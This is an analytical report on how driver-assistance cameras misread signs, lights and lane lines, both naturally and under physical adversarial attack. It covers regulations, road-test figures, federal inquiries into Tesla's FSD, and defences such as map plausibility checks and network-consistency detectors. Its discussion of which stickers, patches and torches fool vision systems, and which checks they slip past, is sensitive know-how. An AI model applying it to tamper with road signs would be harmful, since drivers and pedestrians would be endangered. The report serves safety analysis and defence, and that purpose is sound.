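A system that steers a drifting car back into its lane would address the problem more directly. However, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets international approval rules for Level 2 systems, lets active lane centring suppress emergency steering functions, though not emergency braking. Emergency steering that used the same camera could also treat the same false line as real.

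### How much time the UN steering limits leave

Under the UN regulation, a driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to lift 5 kilograms. For cars, the sideways acceleration in normal lane keeping may not exceed 3 metres per second squared, and its rate of change, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. Manufacturers must also show that drivers can control the system's actions, including those caused by a failure, allowing for reaction time.

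The two motion limits match the example values in ISO 11270, which still allow a car to reach the line of an American highway lane in about a second. Suppose the driver recognises the error at that point and takes another 0.81 seconds to start steering, the average for Paula's drivers. If the car keeps turning as sharply as the limits allow, it will be about 3.4 metres off course by then, almost a full lane width. This is a worst case, because the attack would have to keep working for 1.8 seconds, but even a driver who can easily overpower the steering may react too late.

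### What driver monitoring can catch

UNECE also requires Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds and escalate the warning within three more seconds. It must also warn a driver whose hands have been off the wheel for more than five seconds, but it may wait up to five seconds longer if the driver is watching the road.

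These warnings can get an inattentive driver to watch the road again before the car reaches an altered sign or lane. They are too slow to help once a steering attack has begun, because the car can leave its lane while the driver glances away too briefly to trigger a warning. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

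Current monitoring systems also cannot directly assess whether a driver who is looking at the road understands what is happening, as the regulation acknowledges. The test-track drivers who watched their car drift and did nothing would have passed a check of where their eyes and hands were.

A proposed revision would strengthen the monitoring but also let the car withhold hands-on requests in some situations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway objected that the hands-off provisions and manoeuvres started by the car could bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The UN working group still sent the draft forward for a vote in June 2026. Paula's results suggest that hands-off driving delays the driver's response, because reaching for the wheel and starting to steer took almost half a second.

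### Speed errors leave more time than steering errors

The argument that the driver will step in is much stronger for a false speed limit than for a false lane. Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph misreads a speed limit and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. After three seconds, it has covered 56 metres and reached about 48 mph. It is still in its lane, and the driver has had time to feel the acceleration, look at the speedometer and brake. A road patch can take a car to the edge of its lane in under a second.

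The extra speed can still be dangerous near a bend or a pedestrian crossing. A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 mph and about 39 metres from 48 mph, not counting the distance covered before the driver brakes.

The UN regulation makes speed errors easier to notice. The car must display the limit it has determined and signal a change with a sound or vibration, unless the driver has switched that signal off. Manufacturers may also let the driver confirm or reject a new speed. The system must not assist above the highest speed limit in the country, which would limit the effect of errors such as reading 35 as 85.

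Attacks on signs that make a car stop are harder for the driver to deal with. If an attack hides a stop sign from a car that normally brakes for it, the driver has to notice that the car is not slowing down. At 35 mph, the car travels almost 16 metres for each second the driver hesitates.

If a car brakes for a false stop sign, the driver may have to override it. In a second experiment, Paula and colleagues made a simulated car brake unnecessarily with a lorry behind it. Only 7 of 32 drivers pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. Another 7 pressed the brake, 9 put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and 9 did not move their feet. Half of the drivers had read instructions on how to override the braking, but they did no better than the others. The experiment used emergency braking, though. A car stopping for a false sign would probably slow more gently, giving its driver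 and the one behind more time to react.

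## How often signs, lights and lane markings are misread without an attacker

Cars misread signs, traffic lights and lane lines every day, even when nobody has tampered with them. If these misreadings are common, an attacker adds little to the total, and drivers already have practice in correcting them. Misreadings that end in a crash are also evidence for the later steps of the argument, because they show that a car acted on an error and nobody corrected it in time.

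### The accuracy that EU law requires

The European Union sets a numerical standard for reading speed limits. Regulation 2019/2144 requires new vehicles to have intelligent speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and warns or slows a driver who exceeds it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements and has applied since 6 July 2022. The obligation first covered new types of vehicle. Since 7 July 2024, it has covered all cars registered in the EU for the first time, as Schwarzer notes in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*.

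To gain approval, a car must determine the correct speed limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance on a test drive, and for at least 80 per cent on each of three types of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and dual carriageways. The drive normally covers 400 km of public road, with at least a quarter on each type and at least 15 per cent in darkness. A car can therefore pass with the wrong limit for 40 km. If 100 km of the route is on urban roads, the limit can be wrong for up to 20 km of that stretch.

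A second test checks whether the car recognises signs that are missing from its map. Testers choose at least three different numerical signs, and the car must show the correct number within two seconds of passing each one. With only three signs, a system that recognised each one 74 per cent of the time would still pass the test about 40 per cent of the time (0.74³).

In both tests, the signs have to be undamaged, uncovered, correctly positioned and in view for at least one second. The requirements don't cover blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow. The regulation's preamble lists vandalised and manipulated signs among the things that can confuse a system. Under the preamble, the driver remains responsible and the system only has to make its best effort. Manufacturers therefore don't have to show that a car can read an altered sign.

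The effect of a misread speed limit depends on whether the reading is too low or too high. Suppose a driver is travelling at the 50 km/h limit, but the system reads 30. The driver is 67 per cent above the supposed limit, so in many cars a sound or a vibration in the accelerator pedal starts after three seconds. If the system reads 70 instead, it gives no warning, even if the driver speeds up to 65.

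Manufacturers can choose a version that controls the speed instead of warning the driver. It reduces engine power and, in cars and vans, may also brake, but it must not slow the vehicle at more than 3 metres per second squared. The driver can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator.

### Three cars on British roads

A road test published in 2026 suggests that the EU's measure misses many errors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers, drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for a little over 4,500 miles (7,200 km) on many kinds of road. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the results. Thatcham measured accuracy by distance, as the EU does, and also recorded whether the car displayed the correct limit each time it changed.

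| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Distance with the wrong limit, per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 87 km |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | Just over 20 km |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 16 km |

The two measures differ because a car can stay correct for many kilometres while the limit stays the same. Suppose a 100 km route has 20 limits, one every 5 km, and the car gets five of them wrong, each for 2 km before another sign or the map corrects it. The car is right at 75 per cent of the changes and for 90 per cent of the distance, which is close to the MG's result.

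A driver needs the display most when the limit has just changed, so the lower figures better reflect its usefulness. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham disregarded response times of up to two seconds, so slight delays do not explain these figures. The errors include changes that the car missed as well as those it misread.

Neither measure shows how large the errors were. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were fewer but much larger. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in the United Kingdom, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports Thatcham's warning that such a reading could cause harsh braking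 or acceleration if the car passes it to cruise control. Al-Ani wants systems to apply a simple plausibility check that filters out limits a country does not use.

The figures are good evidence that errors are common, but they come from only three cars in one country. Thatcham considers the three cars' systems representative of 10 per cent of the systems in new cars. The figures also combine camera and map errors, so they do not measure misreading by cameras alone.

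Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance of both the MG and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, as "adequate". Its older road test covered only about 60 miles. A draft of its new protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), proposed testing over at least 2,000 km of public roads in several countries and awarding points for accuracy above 80 per cent, both by distance and at individual events. If Thatcham's scores carried over to that test, the MG would miss the threshold for individual events and the Tesla would narrowly pass it.

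### Why the display shows the wrong limit

Sometimes the camera reads the number correctly but the limit applies to other vehicles. A sign for an exit lane may be visible to drivers staying on the motorway. A sign for lorries may differ from one for cars only by a small plate underneath. The European Commission acknowledges that junctions and merging roads are hard for these systems to interpret, and encourages countries to put clear signs there.

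In several European countries, some lorries, coaches and trailers have a round sticker showing their own maximum speed. To a camera in the car behind, it can look like a small speed limit sign. This is the unintentional counterpart of an appearing attack, although the sticker shows a genuine limit for the vehicle carrying it.

A conditional speed limit may apply only in wet weather, at certain hours or to cars towing a trailer. EU law allows a system that cannot account for such conditions to assume the most common one. The displayed limit may then be wrong on a rainy day even though the camera read the sign correctly.

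American school zones pose the same problem because a lower limit often applies only at certain times. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed through active zones. The US regulator NHTSA had counted four incidents and no crashes when it opened a file in October 2026. The petition concerns driverless cars rather than driver assistance, and the incidents do not show whether the cars misread the signs.

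Al-Ani named electronic signs as a weakness of the Tesla. Many LED signs flash on and off too quickly for people to notice. A camera with a short exposure can catch some of the lights while they are off, so part of a digit may be missing from the image. Al-Ani also said that the Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer.

The remaining causes make the sign itself hard to see. Low sun can wash out the image, and dirt, snow, leaves or deliberate damage can obscure part of a digit. These errors most resemble the misreading and hiding attacks, because the camera captures the sign but the software misinterprets its appearance. The EU's accuracy tests largely exclude these conditions.

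Only some natural errors are evidence of the weakness that adversarial alterations exploit. Training a network to resist stickers would not stop a car from applying a speed limit meant only for lorries. Misreading a dirty sign is a different problem, which a better map of exit lanes would not fix.

### Traffic lights and the inquiry into Full Self-Driving

Traffic lights have fewer distinguishing features than signs, since a light may appear to a camera as only a small coloured disc among other lamps. In July 2021, Tesla owner Jordan Nelson posted a video in which his car repeatedly mistook a low, yellow moon for an amber light and tried to slow down.

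More serious cases involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that can steer through junctions and respond to traffic lights while the driver supervises. A Houston driver complained to the US regulator that FSD was "not recognizing traffic signals" (Carrier Management, 2025). The car reportedly drove through red lights and stopped at green ones, according to AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD*.

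In October 2025, the regulator opened an inquiry into an estimated 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports fall mainly into these groups, and some belong to more than one:

| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
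|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or displaying the wrong signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turning lane, or turning from a lane for straight traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six red-light crashes, the Tesla hit or was hit by another vehicle in the junction, and four caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect a repeatable fault. The agency understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem at that junction.

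Not all of these incidents are natural misreadings. In some, the car stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction. It may have detected the red light and later confused it with another lane's signal, or read the light correctly throughout and made a bad decision. Similarly, a car that turns into an opposing lane may have misread the markings, or detected them correctly and planned the wrong path.

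NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, covers data that could distinguish between these explanations. NHTSA requested a timeline of each crash, including what the system detected, whether the detection was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The request covers signals, signs and markings at railway crossings as well as junctions.

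Complaints about railway crossings have continued. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account that FSD version 14.3.7 did not stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train.

By early September 2026, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA investigation, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's Chinese-language article *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). NHTSA had extended Tesla's deadline for supplying data to 23 February 2026 after the company said it had to review about 8,313 records by hand. The article's total of about 80 reported violations is not evidence of a further rise in 2026, because NHTSA's December letter already listed 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, which also total 80.

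The 80 reports cannot be turned into an error rate, because a driver who brakes in time at a red light has little reason to write to a regulator. Tesla claimed more than 10 billion miles of driving with FSD by May 2026, according to Sina, and 80 reports over that distance would be one report per 125 million miles. The real number of errors must be much higher than the number of reports, though some reports may not involve a misread light.

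A separate federal inquiry examines how FSD performs when glare, fog or dust reduces visibility. Electrek reported that NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more incidents. The inquiry provides stronger evidence of harm from poor visibility, but it covers the system's perception of the road in general, not only of signs or lights.

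The cause of a crash is hard to establish from outside. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed the driver of a Honda. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla told the regulator its driver assistance was engaged. The car may have failed to detect the sign or been using a function that does not stop for signs, or the driver may have pressed the accelerator. The crash is therefore evidence about supervision at Level 2, but not yet about sign recognition.

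### The crash at Mountain View

The best-documented fatal error involving lane markings happened on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California. A Tesla Model X was travelling south on Highway 101 with Autopilot steering when it left its lane at a left-hand exit and entered the gore, the paved triangle between the main road and the exit. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and its 38-year-old driver died.

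In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020), the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the vehicle's steering error to limitations of Autopilot's vision software. The lane markings at the gore were worn.

Worn paint is dangerous at a gore because of the gore's shape. The through lane's left line and the exit lane's right line separate there, and the space between them looks like a new lane that gradually widens. If the detector misses the worn line nearest the car and uses the line on the far side of the gore instead, the centre of the lane it detects shifts towards the barrier. A false-lane attack causes the same kind of error by adding marks.

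The car followed slower traffic until it entered the gore. Its path then appeared clear, so cruise control accelerated the car from about 62 mph toward the 75 mph the driver had set. The forward collision warning did not sound, and automatic emergency braking did not activate. The Board found that Tesla had not designed these systems to detect an obstacle like the crash attenuator, the metal cushion in front of the barrier.

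The driver did not brake or steer away. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and the Board concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. It also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver and his overreliance on Autopilot. The impact was more severe because a crash 11 days earlier had crushed the attenuator and the state had not repaired it.

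Four steps of the argument therefore occurred in this accident without an attacker: the vision software in a production car made an error, the car acted on it, the driver did not intervene, and no other safety system did. The accident is stronger evidence that a lane error can kill than any staged attack, because the staged attacks ended with a test driver in control or a car among cardboard boxes.

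But the driver had more time to react than most victims of a road patch would have. Several seconds passed between the car's first movement to the left and the impact, so an attentive driver could have steered back. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. The crash supports Tesla's view that an attentive driver can correct many errors, but it also shows that this helps little when the driver trusts the car enough to look away.

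### Rain, road works and machine-readable lines

Lane centring also makes frequent, less dramatic errors. In *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring club AAA, cars in heavy traffic centred themselves inadequately once every 11.3 miles on average, or about 55 times per 1,000 km. Drivers had to intervene in 85 per cent of all notable events, which also included poor responses to vehicles cutting in.

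The cars averaged about 21 mph, so the rate applies to slow traffic. It measures poor driving rather than misread lines. A car can detect both lines correctly and still steer too close to one, or vehicles ahead may hide the markings.

Rain makes lane markings harder for a camera to detect. In 2021, the same motoring club sprayed water onto the windscreens of test cars to imitate moderate to heavy rain. Cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane in 69 per cent of the runs. The road was dry, so reduced grip cannot explain the result. The experiment may understate the problem, because reflections on a wet road can also hide the paint.

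Road works can leave too many lines in a camera's view. Workers paint temporary lines and cover or grind off the old ones, but the removed paint often leaves a scar that can look brighter than the valid line in low sun or after rain. A human driver can follow the cones and the traffic ahead, but a detector trained to complete worn lines from a few traces may detect the scar as a lane line. Such training is probably also why Tesla's network detected Keen Lab's stickers as a lane line.

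The sensitivity to worn paint that might have helped at Mountain View can therefore mislead a car at road works.

Better road markings can reduce both kinds of error without changing the car. The 2023 edition of the US *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the Federal Highway Administration's national standard for signs and markings, includes advice for roads used by automated vehicles. It recommends lines at least 6 inches (15 centimetres) wide on motorways, where 4 inches (10 centimetres) had been common. It also recommends chevrons inside the gores at exits, so that the gores don't look like lanes, and continuous lines at the start of road works.

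A wider lane line covers more pixels in the camera image, so more of it remains visible after blur, rain or wear has removed part of it. If a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, a 10-centimetre line 60 metres away is roughly 2.4 pixels wide and a 15-centimetre line about 3.7. Contrast also matters, because white paint on pale concrete can be hard to distinguish at any width.

### How many tampered signs would match natural errors

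Thatcham's figures can be used to estimate how many speed limit errors a car makes without an attacker, for comparison with an attack on the signs. If the limit changes every 5 km, a car meets 200 changes in 1,000 km. The BMW, which gets 9.7 per cent of changes wrong, would make about 19 errors over that distance, the Tesla 35 and the MG 51.

An altered sign adds an error only if the car would otherwise have displayed the right limit. Let d be the increase in the probability of an error at an altered sign. To add as many errors as occur naturally, the number of altered signs a driver has to pass in 1,000 km is

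n = c·e / d

If an attack always works, d is 0.903, because the BMW would otherwise have displayed 90.3 per cent of the limits correctly, and n is about 21. The night-time patch developed by Tsuruoka's group was less effective, reducing recognition of a speed limit sign by an average of 60 percentage points in two production cars. Using 0.6 for d gives 32 altered signs.

The older hiding patterns, which never worked against speed limit signs in the four-car tests, would not be enough. Even with d at 0.05, n would be 388, almost twice the number of signs on the route.

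The assumption of one change every 5 km affects these totals but not the share of signs an attacker would have to alter, which is e/d. The table gives that share for the best and worst cars in Thatcham's test.

| Attack | BMW i5 | MG ZS |
|---|---|---|
| Always works | 11% of signs | 35% of signs |
| Raises errors by 60 percentage points | 16% of signs | 43% of signs |
| Raises errors by 5 percentage points | Impossible | Impossible |

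In a region with 10,000 equally busy speed limit signs, an attacker whose alterations always worked would therefore have to alter more than 1,000 signs to double the BMW's errors, so occasional tampering cannot noticeably change how often a car displays the wrong limit.

The calculation is rough because it combines error rates from some cars with attack results from others, and the patch tests took place at 5 km/h in the dark. It also counts all natural errors as misread signs, although some came from maps. If maps caused half of the BMW's errors, an attacker would need to alter only half as many signs to match the errors from its camera.

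A more serious limitation is that error counts give every error the same weight. Hiding one stop sign at a busy junction may do more harm than misreading hundreds of speed limits by 10 mph. Many natural errors are harmless because they last only a moment, involve a small difference in speed or appear on a display that the driver ignores. An attacker can choose a sign before a sharp bend, a time when few drivers will notice and an error large enough to matter.

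Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10 million natural speed-limit errors leads to an injury, but one in 10,000 does when the error is caused by an altered sign at a carefully chosen bend. Each car the sign fools would then add as much expected harm as 1,000 natural errors, which the BMW would have to drive more than 50,000 km to make. If 500 vulnerable cars passed the sign each day and all acted on it, they would add as much expected harm each day as 500,000 natural errors.

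These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show why a low number of tampered signs is not enough to establish that attacks are unimportant. Their importance also depends on how much more dangerous an error chosen by an attacker is than an average one, and on how many of the passing cars would act on it.

Natural errors can also happen in dangerous places. At Mountain View, the worn lines lay directly in front of a concrete barrier. The same software can also misread the same road layout repeatedly, as the reports from Joppa suggest.

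## Checking a sign reading against maps and other evidence

A plausibility check tests a camera's sign reading against maps, context or other evidence before the car acts on it. In Thatcham's road test, all three cars sometimes displayed speed limits that don't exist in the United Kingdom. Checking the readings against a list of UK limits would have exposed those errors, whatever their cause. A plausibility check therefore doesn't have to detect a sticker or a patch, but it needs evidence that is independent of the camera and reliable at that place.

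### Evidence beyond the sign

The most common source for checking a sign reading is a stored map. The car finds its position by satellite navigation and looks up the speed limit for that road. A map can also supply limits that no camera can read. Highways News' *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance map for carmakers* gives the example of default national limits that apply without a sign.

Mobileye gathers sign locations from vehicles fitted with its cameras, so a car can get the speed limit even when a tree hides the sign or weather has worn it. The same record would help against a hiding attack on a permanent sign, as long as earlier cars had read the sign correctly.

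The road's surroundings can also help check a sign reading. Mobileye (2023) describes a network that uses them to classify the road and estimate a suitable limit when signs are missing or hard to read. A reading of 85 mph on a residential street would conflict with that estimate. The speed of nearby traffic is weaker evidence, because congestion slows cars and many drivers exceed the limit.

### How production cars combine camera and map

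Like Mercedes-Benz, Nissan combines map data with live camera recognition to determine the speed limit displayed in the 2025 Juke Hybrid. An older manual for the Tesla Model S also mentions both detected signs and satellite positioning.

A map isn't compulsory, however. Mobileye (2024) describes the Mobileye 8 system as using satellite positioning but no map data, and lists its three sources as sign recognition, lane relevance and road type, all from the camera. The map supplier HERE argued in *Get ahead with ISA* that camera-only systems would not meet the regulations, but Mobileye obtained certification for one in all 27 EU countries. Each company was promoting its own product. ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, reports that an "overwhelming majority" of carmakers chose HERE's map to comply with the EU rules.

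The manuals give little detail about which source takes priority when the camera and the map disagree. Mercedes-Benz's *Function of Traffic Sign Assist*, for the 2020 V-Class, lists three cases in which the map can change the display without a sign: the car changes roads, it passes a town boundary, or the last detected sign has not appeared again. None covers a camera that reads 50 where the map stores 30.

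The European Commission states in the preamble to its regulation that a real numerical sign should always take precedence over any other information in the car. Since the approval tests include signs missing from the map, a manufacturer cannot simply let the map overrule the camera. The rule makes sense for unaltered signs, but a car that follows it also gives precedence to altered ones. Wang's group found no evidence that its four test cars used maps to check their cameras.

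A car can also withhold a doubtful speed limit or mark it as uncertain. When the limit is uncertain, Tesla's Speed Assist may display none, and its speed warnings then stop working. EU rules let a car that cannot determine the limit display an assumed one with a question mark beside it. A manufacturer could treat a doubtful camera reading similarly.

Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns of faulty navigation data as well as camera errors, such as mistaking a minimum speed limit for a maximum. Another edition of Kia's manual also warns of an unstable connection to the map server. A Mercedes-Benz service bulletin describes cars whose display flashed between American and European speed limit symbols. The causes were a wrongly stored country code and incorrect reference data when a car started without a satellite signal.

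### How much weight to give the map

Suppose a camera reports 85 mph, and it misreads a 35 mph sign as 85 once in 1,000 times. That sounds reliable, but whether to believe the reading depends on how likely an 85 mph limit was on this road in the first place. If the limit must be either 35 or 85, and the camera always reads a real 85 correctly, the probability that the reading is right is

P = p / (p + (1 − p)·m)

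Here p is the probability of an 85 mph limit before the camera sees the sign, and m is the misreading rate, 0.001.

If the map puts the chance of a sign showing 85 at 1 in 100,000, about 100 of every 10 million such signs really show 85. The camera misreads about 10,000 of the others as 85, so only 100 of the 10,100 reports of 85, or about 1 per cent, are correct. On a road where the chance is 10 per cent, 1 million of every 10 million signs really show 85 and the camera misreads 9,000 of the others, so about 99 per cent of the reports are correct.

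The car should reject the reading from McAfee's taped sign if it uses the first map, even without detecting the tape, but it would accept the reading if it uses the second.

Seeing the sign in several frames should not change this result much, because the same strip of tape is in every frame and the errors are therefore not independent. If the software treated them as independent, two identical misreadings would have a probability of one in a million, and P would rise from 1 to 91 per cent. After three frames, P would be 99.99 per cent, so the car would soon overrule a correct map.

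### Limits that are newer than the map

The same calculation can produce the wrong speed limit at road works. Suppose the map stores 70 mph and a temporary sign shows 40. If the software gives 40 a 1-in-100,000 probability, it will reject a correct reading and let the car continue past the workers at 70.

Rejecting every sign reading that conflicts with the map could do more harm than good. If a camera reads 100,000 signs and misreads one in 1,000, it makes about 100 errors. If 1,000 of the 100,000 signs show a new or temporary limit that the map lacks, this rule would stop those errors but also discard about 1,000 correct readings.

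Such gaps are normal. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, so a car can comply with a map that is many months old. Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist* lists recently changed limits, outdated map data and digital or temporary signs among the causes of errors.

A better check allows for temporary changes to the limit. If one in 200 roads with a stored limit of 70 temporarily has a limit of 40, p is 0.005 and a camera reading of 40 is right about 83 per cent of the time. Road works rarely raise a limit, so the car could accept an unexpectedly low reading more readily than an unexpectedly high one, such as 85.

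That policy would give an attacker an easier way to slow cars down. Mobileye warns that braking for a misidentified limit could cause a rear-end collision. A car could reduce this risk by displaying the lower limit at once but slowing gently, or by asking the driver to confirm the limit.

### Rules such as "stop signs are octagons"

Some evidence comes from features shared by signs of the same type. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combined a sign classifier with simpler models that recognised features such as shape and content, and used rules to link their outputs. One kind of rule treats a feature as sufficient, so if the sign is an octagon, it is a stop sign. The other treats it as necessary, so if the sign is a stop sign, it must be an octagon.

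For each possible answer o, the system computes

P(o) ∝ exp( b + w₀·[o matches the classifier] + sum of wₖ·[o satisfies rule k] )

Each bracket equals one if the statement is true and zero otherwise. The weights w, learned from examples, reflect how reliable each model is, and b accounts for some answers being more common than others. Suppose stickers make the classifier output "not a stop sign", with a weight of 2. Another model detects an octagon, and the rule that octagons are stop signs has a weight of 3. With b at zero, "stop sign" scores 3 and "not a stop sign" scores 2. The rule therefore outweighs the classifier, and the probability of a stop sign is e³/(e³ + e²), or 73 per cent.

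The researchers tested the system on stop signs altered with the sticker method from Eykholt's group. The classifier alone was right in 5 per cent of cases, and adding the rules raised this to 87.5 per cent without reducing accuracy on unaltered signs. When combined with the small-rectangle training from Wu's group, the rules raised accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent. They helped less against strong digital noise over the whole image, raising accuracy from 3.6 to 26.1 per cent when the noise changed pixel values by up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale.

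Gürel and colleagues also proved that adding models can help even if each one is mediocre. In a simplified case with n models of each kind, average accuracy on ordinary and attacked signs is at least

1 − exp( −2n(α − ε)² )

where α is the rate at which a model correctly supports an answer and ε the rate at which it wrongly does so. If α − ε is 0.5, two models of each kind guarantee 63 per cent and ten guarantee 99.3 per cent.

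The proof assumes that the models make independent errors, which is doubtful when they all receive the same picture. In the white-box tests, the attacker computed patterns against the main classifier only. The black-box tests included copies of the whole system, but an attacker with full knowledge of every model could try to fool the octagon detector as well. The images were already cropped, as in the original sticker experiments.

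Shape rules cannot distinguish 35 from 85. Nor would they reject a false stop sign on an octagonal poster.

### Comparing two networks on the same image

A car often runs several networks on each frame, and an attack may affect them differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector, which draws boxes, with a segmentation network, which outlines each object. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is

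C = 2·C_det·C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

where C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a match and C_seg is the same share for the segmentation network. If the detector finds ten objects, the other network finds eight and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and C is 0.67. The system flags an image whose score falls below a threshold.

Researchers at the chip company Qualcomm added computed noise to 1,000 street images and tested 30 pairs of networks. With the best pairs, an attacked image scored lower than an unaltered one in 99.9 per cent of comparisons. Surprisingly, these pairs had similar designs. An attack on one network usually disrupted the other too, but the two then detected different false objects.

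Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the check and tried to make both networks give the same wrong answers. For one pair of networks, the average score was 0.91 on ordinary images and 0.1 after a simple attack on the detector. The informed attack raised it to 0.52, but the check still scored attacked images below ordinary ones about 95 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence for the check than a test against attackers who ignore it.

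Most of these results concern noise over the whole image, which disrupts many objects at once. A patch on one sign may hardly change the score. If both networks normally find the same ten objects, and a patch hides one sign from the detector only, C falls from 1 to 0.95, which is still above the average for ordinary images. The researchers report that their system detected a physical patch attack on traffic signs in real time, but this was a small additional test. A car would probably need to compare the networks' outputs for each sign separately.

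The check processed 20 frames a second, so if it wrongly flagged one ordinary frame in 1,000, it would raise 72 false alarms an hour. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would remove many of them. The check also misses the attack if both networks misread a taped 3 as an 8, because their readings match.

### Maps drawn from the same cameras

Some automated-driving systems build a map while driving. A network combines images from cameras around the car into a plan of the nearby road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) explains that this lets the car drive where a stored map is missing, outdated or wrong. But a map built this way depends on the same cameras whose readings it might be used to check.

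Lou, Xu and colleagues found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that these networks tend to draw roads as symmetric. At a fork, the road is asymmetric because one edge turns away while the other continues straight. Without an attack, the widely used model MapTR drew 31 of 100 such scenes as symmetric, and an older model drew 60 that way. About 80 per cent of the training scenes were symmetric, which probably contributed to the bias.

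The researchers exploited this with a bright torch or a printed patch beside the road. When the interference obscures the turn, the network relies more on the opposite edge and draws a straight road. In another version, the road edge on the map turns too early. They tested both versions on 100 recorded scenes, using a standard route planner that relied on MapTR's map.

| Result in recorded scenes | No attack | Torch at a random position | Torch at a computed position | Computed patch |
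|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner could not reach at least one goal | 27% | 34% | 44% | 44% |
| Planned path crossed the real road edge | 10% | 22% | 27% | 21% |

In the second result, a randomly placed torch had most of the effect of a carefully placed one, so much of the danger comes from glare in general.

The group also drove a test car to eight asymmetric places on closed roads and ran MapTR on its camera images. With the torch, the map showed a straight road at all eight, though at one it had done so without interference. The early-turn attack worked at only three places with the torch and two with the patch. These tests show that the effect occurs outside a dataset, but they measured the map, not how a car would drive. In another trial, a passing vehicle briefly hid the turn and caused the same error without an attacker.

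*TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined why such attacks sometimes fail. The network may be able to reconstruct the turn from another visible road edge, which works like a built-in consistency check, but the attacker can disrupt that edge too. Using near-infrared light at up to two points raised the share of scenes with an unreachable goal from 42 to 53 per cent, averaged over three models. The share with an unsafe path rose from 26 to 32 per cent.

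Lou's group trained the network further on 2,471 asymmetric images, but this only partly protected it. Unreachable goals under attack fell by up to 11 percentage points and unsafe paths by up to 3. Adding a laser scanner weakened the attack but did not stop it, because the network still relied on the cameras to recognise parts of the map.

A car that checks its lane camera against a live map built from the same camera counts the same evidence twice, as it would by comparing repeated frames of a taped sign. Shared maps can have a similar weakness because some, such as HERE's speed limit map, use vehicle cameras alongside local government data and other sources. Combining readings from many cars removes chance errors such as glare, but an altered sign that stays in place could mislead every car with the same sign reader. Lou and colleagues warn that false live maps could also corrupt a shared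 map, though they did not test this.

### Attacks that pass the checks

The table gives a rough assessment of how well a check could work if a manufacturer used the available evidence.

| Attack | Evidence against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reads 35 as 85 in a town | Stored limit, road type | Car rejects the reading |
| Patch hides a permanent speed limit sign | Stored limit, other cars' earlier readings | Car still knows the limit |
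| Camera reads 35 as 45 | Stored limit | Car may accept the reading |
| Patch hides a temporary speed limit sign | Signs or cones at the road works | Car probably keeps the old limit |
| Marks create a false lane line at a junction | Detailed lane map, paths of other vehicles | Car may follow the line |

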